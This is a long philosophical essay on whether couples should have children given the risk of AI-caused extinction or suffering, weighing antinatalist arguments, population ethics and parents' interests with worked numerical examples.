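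*Liberal Utilitarianism* describes a couple whose child will be in pain all her life if they conceive now, but who could avoid this by waiting a month. Most people think they should wait. Yet if they don't, and the girl's life is still worth living, she cannot say that waiting would have been better for her, because her parents would have had a different child instead.

The same is true if a couple have a daughter in 2027 and AI kills everyone when she is ten. If they had waited until 2040 to see whether the danger passed, they would have had a different child. As long as the daughter's ten years were worth living, her parents did not make her worse off by having her, so the non-identity problem defeats the simplest version of her complaint.

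A child whose life is not worth living has a stronger claim to have been wronged by being born than one whose good life is cut short. Some have sued for "wrongful life", treating existence itself as the injury. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) test such claims against Joel Feinberg's theory of harm and conclude that few can meet its strict conditions. They still think it can be wrong to have a child in extremely bad circumstances, because doing so can violate a principle of parental responsibility. An argument that it wrongs a child to give them a good life that may be cut short has to define harm without comparing two outcomes, or find a wrong that is not a harm.

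### Harm without consent

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare introduce the question with Jimmy, who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. On the usual definition, nobody harmed him by creating him. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in a 1999 paper on wrongful life, rejects that definition. She holds that pain, disability and death are harms because they are bad conditions to be in, whatever would have happened otherwise. Her argument has four premises:

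1. Everyone who comes into existence suffers serious harm at some point, and everyone dies.
2. Parents impose these harms without the child's consent, since they cannot ask someone who does not exist.
3. Saving people from a greater harm can justify harming them without their consent, but merely giving them a benefit cannot.
4. Creating a child saves her from nothing, because she was in no danger before.

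Most of the dispute is about the claim that benefits are not enough to justify harming someone. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of a burning car. Shiffrin imagines a rich man who can share his wealth with the people of an island only by dropping gold from a plane. One piece breaks an islander's arm. He is now worth millions and may be glad of it, but he still has a complaint against the donor. Shiffrin thinks that having children is morally hazardous and that parents may owe their children something for it, but she does not conclude that nobody should have them.

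Shiffrin's critics can reply that parents often accept risks for a child's pleasure. A girl who learns to ride a horse may break her arm, yet her parents can let her ride even though riding doesn't save her from a greater danger. *Against Anti-natalism* describes a child who scratches her knee in a playground and soon gets up grinning, and calls it shocking to claim that her parents wronged her by creating her. The example is weak because Shiffrin is concerned with serious harms, and a scratched knee is not one. But the reply is still persuasive for a child who breaks a leg or loses a grandparent and remains glad to be alive.

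Another reply is that parents may presume consent, because almost everyone would choose to live. In *If You Must Give Them a Gift* (2024), the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry offers himself as a counterexample. He describes his life as relatively good, but says he would accept an offer to end his consciousness if a physical double carried on his life and nobody ever noticed. He expects most people to refuse the offer. Parents can therefore presume only that their child would probably consent, which falls short of actual consent. Häyry also doubts the whole argument, because asking what a nonexistent being would agree to treats it as though it already existed. This doubt weakens both sides, since a nonexistent being can neither agree nor object.

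Other defenders of parenthood say that parents can make up for the harm later or take strong measures to reduce it. Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, finds these replies less persuasive than they first appear and thinks the argument remains a serious challenge. The threat from AI weakens both replies further. Parents can vaccinate a child or teach her to swim, but few can do anything to reduce the risk of extinction, and if extinction comes early, they will have had little time to make up for the harm.

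AI adds little to Shiffrin's argument, which already treats death as a harm that every parent imposes. A 10% chance of extinction makes an early death more likely for a child who was certain to die eventually. Anyone who thinks ordinary parents have an answer to Shiffrin must therefore decide how much extra risk parents can impose before that answer fails, and her premises don't provide a threshold. One parent who commented on *Raising children on the eve of AI* accepted that having a child cannot be consensual, added that much of parenting isn't either, and thought that parents can only apologise.

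### Pain that nobody feels

The best-known antinatalist, David Benatar, argues that coming into existence is always a harm, however good the life. He compares pain and pleasure in two cases:

| | The child exists | The child never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because it deprives nobody |

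Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, and no worse as far as pleasure is concerned, because a child who never exists does not miss the pleasure. Never existing would therefore have an advantage and no disadvantage, even compared with a blissful life containing a single headache. Benatar also uses this comparison to explain the procreation asymmetry, the view that foreseeable misery counts against creating a child while foreseeable happiness does not count in favour.

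Many critics deny that absent pain can be good if it is good for nobody. *Benatar and Beyond* (2023) accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better. One reason to doubt that inference is that absent pleasure can be "not bad" without being as good as pleasure. Suppose a life contains pleasure worth 100 and pain worth 10, for a total of 90. Even if the absence of that pain would be worth 10, the life is still better than never existing.

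Benatar answers with an example of two people, one who often falls ill but recovers quickly and one who is never ill but would recover slowly. Quick recovery is good for the first person, but it gives him no advantage over the second, who doesn't need it. Benatar thinks pleasure is similarly good for those who exist but no advantage over never existing. The comparison is doubtful, since quick recovery is valuable only because illness is bad, whereas a child can enjoy a swim without recovering from anything.

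Leak (2026) reports in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* that Benatar calls the asymmetry "insufficient" to reach antinatalism without a second argument, that life is much worse than people think. Benatar lists hunger, tiredness, itches, frustration, grief and disease. He thinks people are content because they tend to be optimistic, lower their expectations when things go badly and compare their lives with others'. Most people's contentment may be partly a bias, but Benatar accepts that it also makes their lives better.

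Leak argues that if life is as bad as Benatar claims, death would usually spare people harm that outweighs the good it takes from them. Benatar rejects that conclusion. He accepts the deprivation account, on which death is bad because it deprives people of the good they would have had, and adds that death is also bad because it annihilates them. Leak thinks neither reason is strong enough to block the conclusion, and a reader may take this as a reason to doubt that life is so bad.

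The dispute matters for AI risk because the asymmetry leads to the same conclusion whether the chance of extinction is zero or 50%. If Leak is right about what the second argument implies, a quick extinction would count slightly in favour of having a child, since it would shorten a bad life. Worried parents will find that absurd. They fear for their child because they expect her life to be good and think losing it would be terrible, so they already disagree with Benatar.

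### Refusing the gamble

Häyry's own argument requires only that a life can be bad. In *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome* (2004), he starts from the beliefs that it is irrational to choose an action that can realistically lead to the worst possible outcome, and that having a child can always do so when the alternative is not to have one. For the possible child, the value of not being born is zero, while the value of being born may be positive, zero or negative. The maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcome, therefore ranks not having a child above having one.

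He makes the moral argument separately because he does not think an act is wrong just because it is irrational. In his view, causing avoidable suffering is wrong, and every child suffers. He also thinks parents gamble with someone else's life and can be blamed for this even if the child turns out to be happy. He says the probability of a terrible life "does not necessarily matter", since it is always a real possibility. As evidence that some lives are bad, he points to people who have sued over being born and sincerely see their lives as worse than not existing.

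Häyry reports in *Children into this world?* (2022) that colleagues called his attitude to risk ridiculously timid and objected that people who reasoned this way could not do anything. The objection is not quite fair, because not having a child guarantees that nothing bad happens to that child. Most other choices could end in disaster either way, since a person who stays at home to avoid the road can die in a fire.

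But maximin has a worse problem, because it ranks choices only by their worst possible outcomes. It would forbid having a child who had a one-in-a-billion chance of a life worth −1 and was otherwise sure of a life worth 100. It would have forbidden every birth in history, because a terrible life was always possible. AI risk doesn't change the ranking, even if it makes such a life more likely.

Häyry later conceded that his first version was perhaps too categorical. He compares the choice to inheriting a box that probably contains jewellery but may contain explosives. The owner can keep it shut or give it to a stranger, who will not be able to resist opening it. Häyry admits that giving it away might be rational if the stranger were in dire need. But a child who does not exist has no needs, so this exception does little to justify having one.

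His revised argument lets the couple decide what quality of life would be too low for their child and how probable it would have to be before they refused the risk. He wrote it for people who worry about climate change and environmental damage, and he expects them to take a "reasonably probable" risk seriously. For a couple worried about AI, this version does depend on the forecast. But the reference probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% are chances of an early death, and a happy childhood that ends suddenly is not a life of low quality, so the couple would need a separate estimate of how likely their child is to have a miserable life.

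Vance argues in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* that every child faces such a high risk of severe harms that her life is not worth starting, even if it is worth living overall. Magnusson (2022) notes in *On Risk‑Based Arguments for Anti‑natalism* that such arguments have the advantage of not depending on Benatar's claims about existence. They can also become stronger as the world gets more dangerous. Yet most people who reach old age have been through a serious illness or lost someone they loved. If that much severe harm does not make ordinary parenthood wrong, a further 1% chance of a quick death is unlikely to do so, though a further 50% chance might.

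*Liberal Utilitarianism* argues more simply that abstaining is the morally safe choice, because having a child may be wrong but not having one cannot wrong the child. This is hard to fault as far as the child is concerned. However, the argument doesn't depend on AI risk and would have been equally sound in 1990. It also leaves out what the couple lose if they wanted a child.

### Accepting the same risk for oneself

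The philosopher Rivka Weinberg looks for a position between permitting nearly all procreation and permitting almost none. According to a review of her book *The Risk of a Lifetime* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she regards having a child as a risk mainly to the child. One of her two conditions for taking that risk is that the parents want a child in order to take responsibility for raising it. A couple who mainly wanted comfort in frightening times would fail this condition however small the danger.

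The other condition, as quoted in Public Discourse, permits parents to impose a risk if it would not be irrational for them to accept it "as a condition of [their] own birth" in exchange for permission to have children at the same risk. They have to assume that they will exist either way, so they cannot argue that a dangerous life is better than none, which is how Wise and Mowshowitz defend having children. Weinberg's reason, as quoted in *To be or not to be?*, is that "Nobody needs to exist", so existence cannot excuse negligence. The test also avoids the non-identity problem, because it depends on whether the parents took an unreasonable risk, not on whether they made the child worse off.

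Weinberg states the test without numbers, but we can calculate it with the invented values from earlier. A full life in which a person is allowed to have children is worth 100, and a life cut short by a quick extinction is worth 20. People who refuse the bargain are sure of a long life but are not allowed to have children under such a risk, so their lives are worth somewhat less than 100. People who accept are allowed to have children if they survive the dangerous 20 years. Accepting is better if permission to have children is worth more than 80 times the probability of extinction.

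| Chance of extinction within 20 years | What permission to have children must be worth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 40 |

If the risk from AI is 1%, almost anyone who wants children can have them without wronging them. That risk is slightly smaller than an American child's existing chance of dying before 20, which few people regard as a reason to forbid parenthood.

If the risk is 10%, permission to have a child has to be worth about a twelfth of a full life to the prospective parent. Many parents would value having their children far more than that. The test requires only that accepting the risk not be irrational, so a couple who strongly want a child can pass. Someone who was only mildly interested would fail, and should not impose on a child a risk they would refuse for themselves.

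If the risk is 50%, parenthood would have to supply two-fifths of everything good in a life. Some people may truthfully say that it does, but they would be accepting an even chance of dying at about age ten, before they could have any children. For most people the risk would outweigh the benefit, so the test counts against having a child. It would also count against most parents before modern medicine, whose children faced similar odds, though those parents had less choice. A couple would give up less by not having a child now if the danger may soon pass and they are young enough to wait.

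The result of this test depends on how much the parents want children, which is a weakness because the danger to the child is the same either way. Two boys face the same 10% risk even if one's mother longed for a child and the other's was lukewarm, and it is odd that only the second boy should have a complaint. Weinberg could answer that the test weighs the parents' interest against the child's, so the strength of the parents' interest ought to matter. A more cautious version, closer to the work of John Rawls that influenced her, would have people choose without knowing whether they would want children, and fewer would then accept a 10% risk.

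### Futures worse than death

The figures in the table apply to a child who has some happy years and dies quickly. AI might instead leave people alive in conditions worse than death. The parents could then no longer use the non-identity problem to argue that they had not wronged the child, because a child whose life is not worth living can complain of that life without having to point to a better one they could have had.

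Lasting oppression is the easier of these futures to imagine. A government or a small group could use AI to watch everyone and crush all opposition, so that its rule never ended. Past police states give this fear some basis in history. But many people who lived in them were still glad to be alive, so even permanent oppression would not necessarily make every life worse than never existing, though extreme suffering without escape would. Some people fear that an AI system might keep humans alive to experiment on them, since a powerful system would need few resources to do so, but there is hardly any evidence that one would.

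Researchers use the term s-risk for the danger of suffering on an enormous scale. Max Daniel argued in a 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI. Kaj Sotala, who also worked on s-risks, has said that some of his colleagues thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions. Others who have considered the question think extreme suffering is far less likely.

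These comparisons are of little use to parents, because an s-risk depends on the total amount of suffering, whoever suffers it. A thousand copies of today's Earth would count, and so might vast numbers of suffering computer programs. Either could happen without anyone torturing a child born in 2027. The surveys of researchers and forecasters do not measure the risk to an individual child either, because they included no questions about lives worse than death.

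Even a small probability could matter if the life were bad enough. If such a life is worth −400, as in an earlier example, a 1% chance of it instead of a full life lowers the expected value by 5 on the table's scale, as much as a 6% chance of quick extinction does. The value that permission to have children must have would then rise to 5.8, 13 and 45. If the chance is one in 10,000, the reduction is only 0.05. But the −400 is invented, and a life of endless torture could be far worse. At −10,000, a 1% chance would lower the expected value by 101, which is more than parenthood could be worth to anyone. The answer then depends on how likely such a life is and how bad it would be, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

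Wise leaves this case unresolved and says she finds it very difficult to think about. Ordinary parenthood already carries some chance that the child's life will be worse than death, through war, torture or agonising disease, and most people accept that chance without estimating it. AI gives them a new reason to hesitate if it noticeably increases that chance. It might, but so far the case that it does consists almost entirely of argument.

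## How much the value of a possible life counts

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about having a child, and a better forecast of AI would not resolve that disagreement. Suppose a husband and wife both think their child would have a 95% chance of a good life and a 5% chance of a terrible one, and that the terrible life would be ten times as bad as the good one would be good. He thinks the likely happiness is a reason to have the child. She thinks the possible misery is a reason not to, and that the happiness a child would have is no reason to create one.

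The expected values in the earlier examples took the husband's side, because they added the value of a good life to the sum.

### The total view

On the total view, one state of the world is better than another if and only if it contains more total value. A new happy life raises that total just as an improvement in an existing life does. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked readers to compare a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings. He could not help preferring the second, and many people feel the same.

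The total view also has consequences that few people like. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, points out that it makes remaining childless normally wrong and can favour a larger population in which everyone is worse off than anyone was before. Parfit called an extreme case of the latter the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people whose lives are worth 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are worth 1 each, barely above zero, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher.

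Ordinary judgements about public safety don't follow the total view either. When people work out what a safer road is worth, they count the lives it saves but ignore the survivors' future descendants, whose total happiness would usually be much greater than that of the survivors. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, takes this example from John Broome, who argued for almost fifteen years against the intuition that adding people is neutral and admitted that he still found it compelling.

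### The procreation asymmetry

The wife in the example accepts the procreation asymmetry. McMahan named it, but the argument for it began with Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). The paper defends utilitarianism, the theory that people should act to increase happiness, against the charge that it obliges everyone to have as many happy children as possible.

Narveson imagines a king who promises the people of Fervia a great increase in their happiness, and plans to deliver it by annexing a city of very happy Martians. The average happiness of Fervians will rise, but no Fervian will be any happier, and the people would be right to feel cheated. Narveson thinks that having a happy child increases happiness only in this empty sense, because the child did not exist before and so cannot be happier than before.

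A miserable child is different because people can break a duty to relieve suffering only if somebody suffers. A childless couple have failed nobody, but if they have a child they knew would be in pain all her life, there is a person whose suffering they could have prevented. Narveson compares this with the duty to keep promises, which doesn't require people to make many of them.

McMahan replies that the argument about the missing "before" explains only half of the asymmetry. If being born cannot make a child happier, it cannot make her more miserable either, and Narveson accepts this. The duty not to have a miserable child must then rest on something else. McMahan suggests the principle that an act is wrong only if somebody could complain that it was worse for them. This would support both halves of the asymmetry if being conceived can count as a harm, but it faces the non-identity problem,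 because it does not imply that a couple should wait to have a healthier child.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to explain both the asymmetry and why the couple should wait. He thinks philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to produce. In his view, the reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing. A couple have a reason to make sure that, if they have a child, her life goes well. They can satisfy it either by having a child whose life goes well or by having no child.

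But the comparison with promises is weaker than it looks, because keeping a promise mostly avoids a wrong, whereas a happy life seems good in itself. A supporter of the total view can therefore ask why having no child should be just as satisfactory as having a happy one. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but argue that it depends on a further asymmetry it doesn't explain. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick uses one of his central terms in two senses.

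Tamras (2025) argues in *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions* that a child's well-being strengthens or cancels other reasons for creating her, but is not itself a reason for or against doing so. Similarly, good weather might strengthen the reasons for a picnic without being the point of having one. A couple's wish for a family could be a reason to have a child if the child's life would be good, but not if it would be terrible.

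Frick concedes that a decisive argument against people who count happiness and misery alike in a possible life would be hard to find. Each side's view has an implication that seems false, and a thoughtful couple may end up unsure.

### Whether existing can be better than never existing

Much of this argument seems to depend on whether a person can be better off for having been created. A daughter can say that never existing would have been worse for her, just as Job, in the Bible, cursed the day he was born because he thought never existing would have been better. But if her parents had not had her, nobody would have been worse off.

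One possible solution is the view mentioned earlier, that her life can be good for her without being better than the alternative. McMahan sees no obstacle to giving nonexistence a value of zero. The zero means only that there is no happiness or misery to count until a life begins, not that people who never exist feel neutral.

The couple could still disagree after solving this puzzle. The wife could accept that existing is better for a happy child but still think that nobody is let down if the child never exists. Even if existing is not better for the child, the husband could still think that a good life makes the world better.

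Another philosopher, L. W. Sumner, suggested a reason to count only part of the child's happiness. Conception is only one cause of a happy life, and years of care are another, so he thought it should get only a fraction of the credit, like one vote when a candidate wins with exactly the 100 needed. McMahan answers that if one of those votes were missing, the candidate would lose. He adds that the same reasoning would excuse parents from most of the responsibility for a wretched child's misery. Sumner's argument therefore doesn't support counting happiness for less while counting misery in full.

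### The views in one formula

Let *q* be the chance of a terrible life, G the value of a good life, B the badness of a terrible one and *w* the weight given to the happiness of a person one creates. If nothing else matters, the sum favours having the child when

*w*(1 − *q*)G > *q*B

On the total view *w* is 1, and on the strictest form of the asymmetry it is 0. The highest chance of a terrible life that a couple can accept at a given weight is *q* = *w*G / (*w*G + B), where the two sides are equal.

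| Weight given to created happiness | Break-even risk if B = 4G | If B = 10G | If B = 100G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column uses the values from the earlier example, in which a full life was worth 100 and a miserable one −400. If the risk is 5% and B is 10G, the husband, who gives happiness a weight of 1, should have the child, but someone who gives it a weight of 0.5 should narrowly decide against having one.

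McMahan's definition allows a weight between 0 and 1, since the prospect of happiness can be "only a relatively weak" reason under it. Such a weight makes the decision very sensitive to small risks. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduces the acceptable risk about as much as making the terrible life ten times worse would. A couple could therefore spend months debating whether the risk is 3% or 6% when they really disagree about the weight, *w*.

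The bottom row shows the problem with a weight of zero. Every child has some chance of a terrible life, so having a child would never be justified, with or without AI. Benatar endorses that conclusion, for his own reasons. Most people who accept the asymmetry do not, and Frick argues that accepting it does not commit them to antinatalism.

Frick also mentions a version in which happiness counts only above a certain level. Someone who held this view might see no reason to create an ordinary happy person but a strong reason to create someone who would live for 1,400 years in a world without want. The hopeful forecasts about AI would then matter a great deal to their decision about having children.

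### When nobody knows how the life will go

The problem with a weight of zero also arises when there is no uncertainty. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) gives an example in which Adam already exists and has a good life, and somebody can create Eve, Cain and Abel without making Adam worse off. Eve and Cain would have good lives and Abel a slightly bad one. If only complaints matter, creating the three is wrong, because Abel could complain about his life and nobody could complain about not being created. Since any future population will contain some bad lives, the same reasoning would favour extinction.

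Thomas does not find this compelling. He uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. A man who runs into a burning house to save a stranger has a reason that justifies risking his life, but staying outside would not have been wrong. Similarly, Eve's and Cain's happiness cannot oblige anyone to create them but may justify creating them together with Abel. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* proposes a similar view, on which happiness gives a reason that permits creating a life but does not require it.

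To get from groups to a single uncertain child, Thomas uses three principles. They can be followed with a child who has a one-in-ten chance of a terrible life:

1. Replace the child with ten children who would all share the same fate. Thomas assumes that multiplying identical interests does not change what anyone ought to do.
2. Rearrange the luck so that exactly one of the ten has a terrible life, whatever happens, while each still has a one-in-ten chance of being that one. Each child's prospects are the same as before, so the verdict should be too.
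3. Let it be the same child every time. The number of good and bad lives has not changed, so again the verdict should be the same.

The couple's gamble has become a choice without uncertainty between having no children and having ten, one of whom will be miserable. A theory must imply the same thing about the gamble as it does about this choice.

Thomas describes one theory of this kind. If a couple's choice affects nobody else, it depends on the child's expected welfare, (1 − *q*)G − *q*B. A negative result counts against having the child, but a positive result doesn't count in favor. The break-even risk is the same as on the total view, 9% if B is 10G and 1% if B is 100G. Above that risk, having a child is impermissible, and below it, the couple may choose either way. The theory therefore permits ordinary parenthood, which would be ruled out if G had a weight of zero, without requiring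 anyone to have children.

The theory is also "hard" in Thomas's sense, which means that nobody should create happy people at a cost to those who already exist. This implies, uncomfortably, that a couple who would be slightly less happy with a child should not have one if the child would benefit nobody else. On the "soft" alternative, the child's good life can justify that cost. The soft version seems more reasonable for parents, who are usually free to make sacrifices of their own.

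Some people would have one child with a 10% risk of a miserable life, but not ten children of whom one will be miserable. The single child also has a 90% chance of a good life, whereas the miserable child among the ten gains nothing from the happiness of the other nine. Anyone who holds this view must reject one of Thomas's three principles. The second principle is also open to doubt for AI risk, because an AI catastrophe would strike a whole generation together, while most misfortunes strike children one at a time. Under Thomas's principles, this makes no difference as long as each child's chances are the same.

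### Risk aversion

The husband gives happiness its full weight, but he might still be reluctant to gamble with a life. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. Her method starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from a better one, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting it. In ordinary expected value that function is just the probability, but a cautious person might use its square.

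If G is 100, B is 1,000 and the risk is 5%, the ordinary expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. The cautious calculation starts with the bad outcome, −1,000, and adds the 1,100 difference between the two outcomes multiplied by 0.95², or about 0.90, instead of 0.95. The result is about −7, so the husband would agree with his wife that they should not have the child, though for a different reason. His break-even risk would fall from 9.1% to 4.7%, or from 1% to 0.5% if B is 100 times G.

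Caution of this degree has about the same effect as halving *w*, but the two are different beliefs. A risk-averse person would still see a reason to create someone certain to be happy, while a person with a weight of zero would not. Risk aversion is also less extreme than Häyry's maximin rule, which ignores the good outcome whenever the bad one is possible at all.

People may reasonably disagree about how cautious to be on someone else's behalf. An investor can take big risks with his own savings and still owe more care to a client whose risk tolerance he doesn't know, and a child who does not exist has no known risk tolerance. Parents who reason this way would be counting the same fear twice if they had already raised B because the thought of a terrible life frightens them.

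### Quick extinction in the same sum

A happy childhood that ends in a quick extinction does not belong on the side of the formula with the terrible life. It is a small good, worth 20 in the earlier examples, and it replaces a larger one. If *p* is the chance of such an extinction, the sum favours having the child when

*w*[(1 − *p* − *q*) × 100 + *p* × 20] > *q*B

The next table assumes B is 1,000 and shows how much weight a couple must give to created happiness for the sum to favour having a child.

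| Chance of quick extinction | Weight needed with a 1% chance of a terrible life | With a 5% chance | With a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.91 | 2.00 |

Raising the chance of extinction from 1% to 50% (first column) less than doubles the necessary weight. Raising the chance of a terrible life from 1% to 10% (top row) increases it elevenfold, to more than even the total view allows.

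If a possible child's happiness carries zero weight as a reason to have the child, the chance of quick extinction doesn't affect the calculation, because it makes no difference whether a happy life would be long or short. So neither spouse should let P(doom) alone decide what they owe the child.

A life that ends in a slow extinction could instead count as a terrible one. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, argues that a catastrophe that ends humanity could cause a kind of suffering that other catastrophes do not, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world.

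### One child and the future of humanity

People who fear extinction often fear losing everything humanity might have become, which is a separate matter from what happens to one child. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and groups philosophers by their views on being extinct.

- Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. If everyone freely chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened. Torres mostly accepts this position.
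- Further-loss views hold that the absence of humanity is an additional loss. It may include all the happiness of future people, unfinished projects such as science, or art that nobody is left to see.
- Pro-extinctionist views hold that the absence of humanity would be better than its continuation. Nearly all their defenders still condemn killing people to bring it about.

The loss of future lives can be enormous. Torres cites Carl Sagan's calculation that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if the population stayed constant for ten million years and each person lived for a century. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone would prevent all future generations from existing.

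None of this bears much on a couple's decision. Their child would be one of well over 100 million born that year, and humanity's chance of surviving AI would be practically the same without her. The possible loss of 500 trillion lives is therefore practically the same whether or not they have her, so it cancels out of the comparison. A couple can believe that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen and still be free to have a child. They would be mistaken to add the loss of humanity's future to the harm their daughter might suffer.

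An example that McMahan discusses suggests that people easily confuse the value of a possible life with the value of humanity's survival. After a nuclear war, the few survivors are sterile and their lives are barely worth living. By making some sacrifices, they could raise a large number of test-tube babies who would be quite happy. Many people think they should, which seems to support the total view. McMahan suspects that people think this partly because humanity would otherwise die out. If the population were going to recover slowly anyway, he thinks the example would be much less persuasive.

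Someone who accepts the asymmetry can't appeal to the happiness of future people to explain why extinction would be so bad. Narveson accepted this and saw no moral point in the existence of a human race as such, but Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival. McMahan has also tried to explain why extinction would be the worst outcome, though Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, thinks a critical step is still missing.

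### Why a reason to have children is not a duty

The total view holds that creating happy people is good, but it does not by itself imply that everyone who could have a happy child must do so. It only ranks states of the world. A duty to have children requires a further principle, that people must always bring about the best state they can. That principle would also oblige most people in rich countries to give away much of their income. People who reject it for money can reject it for children too.

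Having a child also means a pregnancy and about two decades of care, and people are seldom morally required to sacrifice that much, even to save a life. Someone who thinks they are required to would still have to ask whether the same years and money could do more good for people who already exist.

Narveson distinguished duties from considerations that merely give people a moral inducement. "To assert a duty is to deny the permissibility of the opposite," he wrote. He could think of only one situation in which people might have a duty to have children, when a population would suffer if it did not grow, and he thought such situations exceedingly rare.

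The husband can therefore give full weight to their child's likely happiness without accusing his wife of wronging anyone if she refuses. Her case against having the child could be stronger, because most people agree that it is wrong to create someone whose chance of a terrible life is high enough. If the risk is below that level, he has a reason to have the child that she need not share, and they still have to decide whether they want one.

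## What the parents stand to gain, lose and regret

Parenthood could bring the couple decades of love and company, but they would also lose sleep, money and, if they take AI risk seriously, some peace of mind.

### Planning for the world that survives

People who worry about AI often reason that the choice matters most if the world survives, so they should do whatever would be best in that case. If AI kills everyone in ten years, a couple will have lost nearly everything with or without a child, but if it doesn't, they may live with their choice for another fifty years. Yoreth had reasoned this way for years before starting to doubt it. Someone in another online discussion called having a child a freeroll, a poker term for a bet that can win but cannot lose. On this view, a child is a great thing to have if AI goes well, and the choice makes no difference if everyone dies.

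AI risk does make some difference to the parent, because ten years with a child differ from ten years without one. Suppose that parenthood is worth 10 to someone if the world survives, and that childlessness is worth 0 either way. If the catastrophe comes in year 10, parenthood might be worth +2 if the good years outweighed the hard ones, or −2 if they did not. These invented numbers cover only the parent's own interests. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, parenthood is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* in the first case and 10(1 − *p*) − 2*p* in the second.

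| Chance of catastrophe in year 10 | Value of parenthood if the ten years are worth +2 | If they are worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 83% | 3.4 | About 0 |
| 95% | 2.4 | −1.4 |

If the ten years are worth +2, parenthood is the better choice at every probability. If they are worth −2, it is the better choice until the risk exceeds about 83%, which is more than almost anyone expects within ten years. That limit would fall to 50% if the ten years were worth −10, and to 10% if they were worth −90.

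In a quick extinction, the parents would die with their child and have no time to grieve, so a loss that large would have to come from the years before. In a catastrophe that killed many people but not everyone, some parents could outlive their child, and most of them would find −2 absurdly low.

The argument applies only if the choice doesn't affect the risk and the person already wants children. The first condition excludes the few people whose work on AI safety would suffer if they became parents. The second excludes people who would be worse off as parents. If parenthood would be worth −3 to someone in a world that survives, planning for survival means staying childless. The argument shows at most that AI leaves a person's existing reasons to have a child intact, not that it adds a new one.

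In the table, having a child now is also worth 10 in every world that survives. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of an ordinary future, and a 40% chance that AI transforms life so much that an earlier decision about children hardly matters to the parents. If having a child is worth −2 when extinction follows and 0 in the transformed future, the sum is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, compared with 4 in the table's 50% row, although the risk of extinction is the same.

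### People who decided differently

In a post of advice for people worried about AI, Mowshowitz (2023) recommends living a normal life, even to those who expect a catastrophe soon. He thinks a catastrophe is very likely if someone builds superhuman AI in the near future. But he sees few ways to gain much in a doomed future by giving up a lot in a normal one, and he thinks that even on the shortest timelines, people would live long enough to face the consequences of reckless choices. He therefore says yes to having children, who he says improve their parents' lives even if the world then ends. He would reconsider only for a handful of people who are unusually well placed to reduce the danger.

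One father who answered Yoreth had decided against a second child because his estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%. But he added that much depends on whether a person is working to reduce AI risk and whether a child would interfere with that work, as he said it would in his case. His decision is not a counterexample to the survival argument, because it doesn't meet the first condition.

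The very pessimistic respondent who was having a child that year had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. This respondent offered the pregnancy as proof that they meant what they said about the value of a short life. The two parents probably disagreed less about AI than about how much their own work would suffer.

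In *Mourning a life without AI*, a 2025 essay, Nikola Jurkovic writes that he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's but now expects to have no children. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, and in the comments he put his P(doom) at about two-thirds. In a utopia, he might be able to raise simulated children, but he would not want children who felt nothing, and he thinks it would be wrong to make children who could feel live in a simulation worse than the world outside it.

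At a two-thirds risk of catastrophe, parenthood is still worth 2 in the table, even if the years before the catastrophe are worth −2. Jurkovic must therefore expect those years to be worse than that, or expect less from parenthood if the world survives. His essay suggests he expects less from parenthood, because he thinks AI will end the ordinary future in which he wanted a family, whether or not the world survives.

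His readers disagreed about how to value the years a family would have before a catastrophe. One thought it acceptable to have a child who would probably die at 10 or 20, and would rather "lose a war with one more person on my team". Another dreaded being unable to defend a small child against a superintelligence. Even if they agreed on the risk, the first would count those years as a reason to have a child and the second as a reason not to.

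### Early costs and late rewards

Another of Yoreth's respondents said the difficulty of parenting comes early, while the rewards start high and keep growing. The institute's employee similarly said that new parents get through one to three years in a state they could not sustain, so anyone who expects disaster within two years has a good reason not to spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant.

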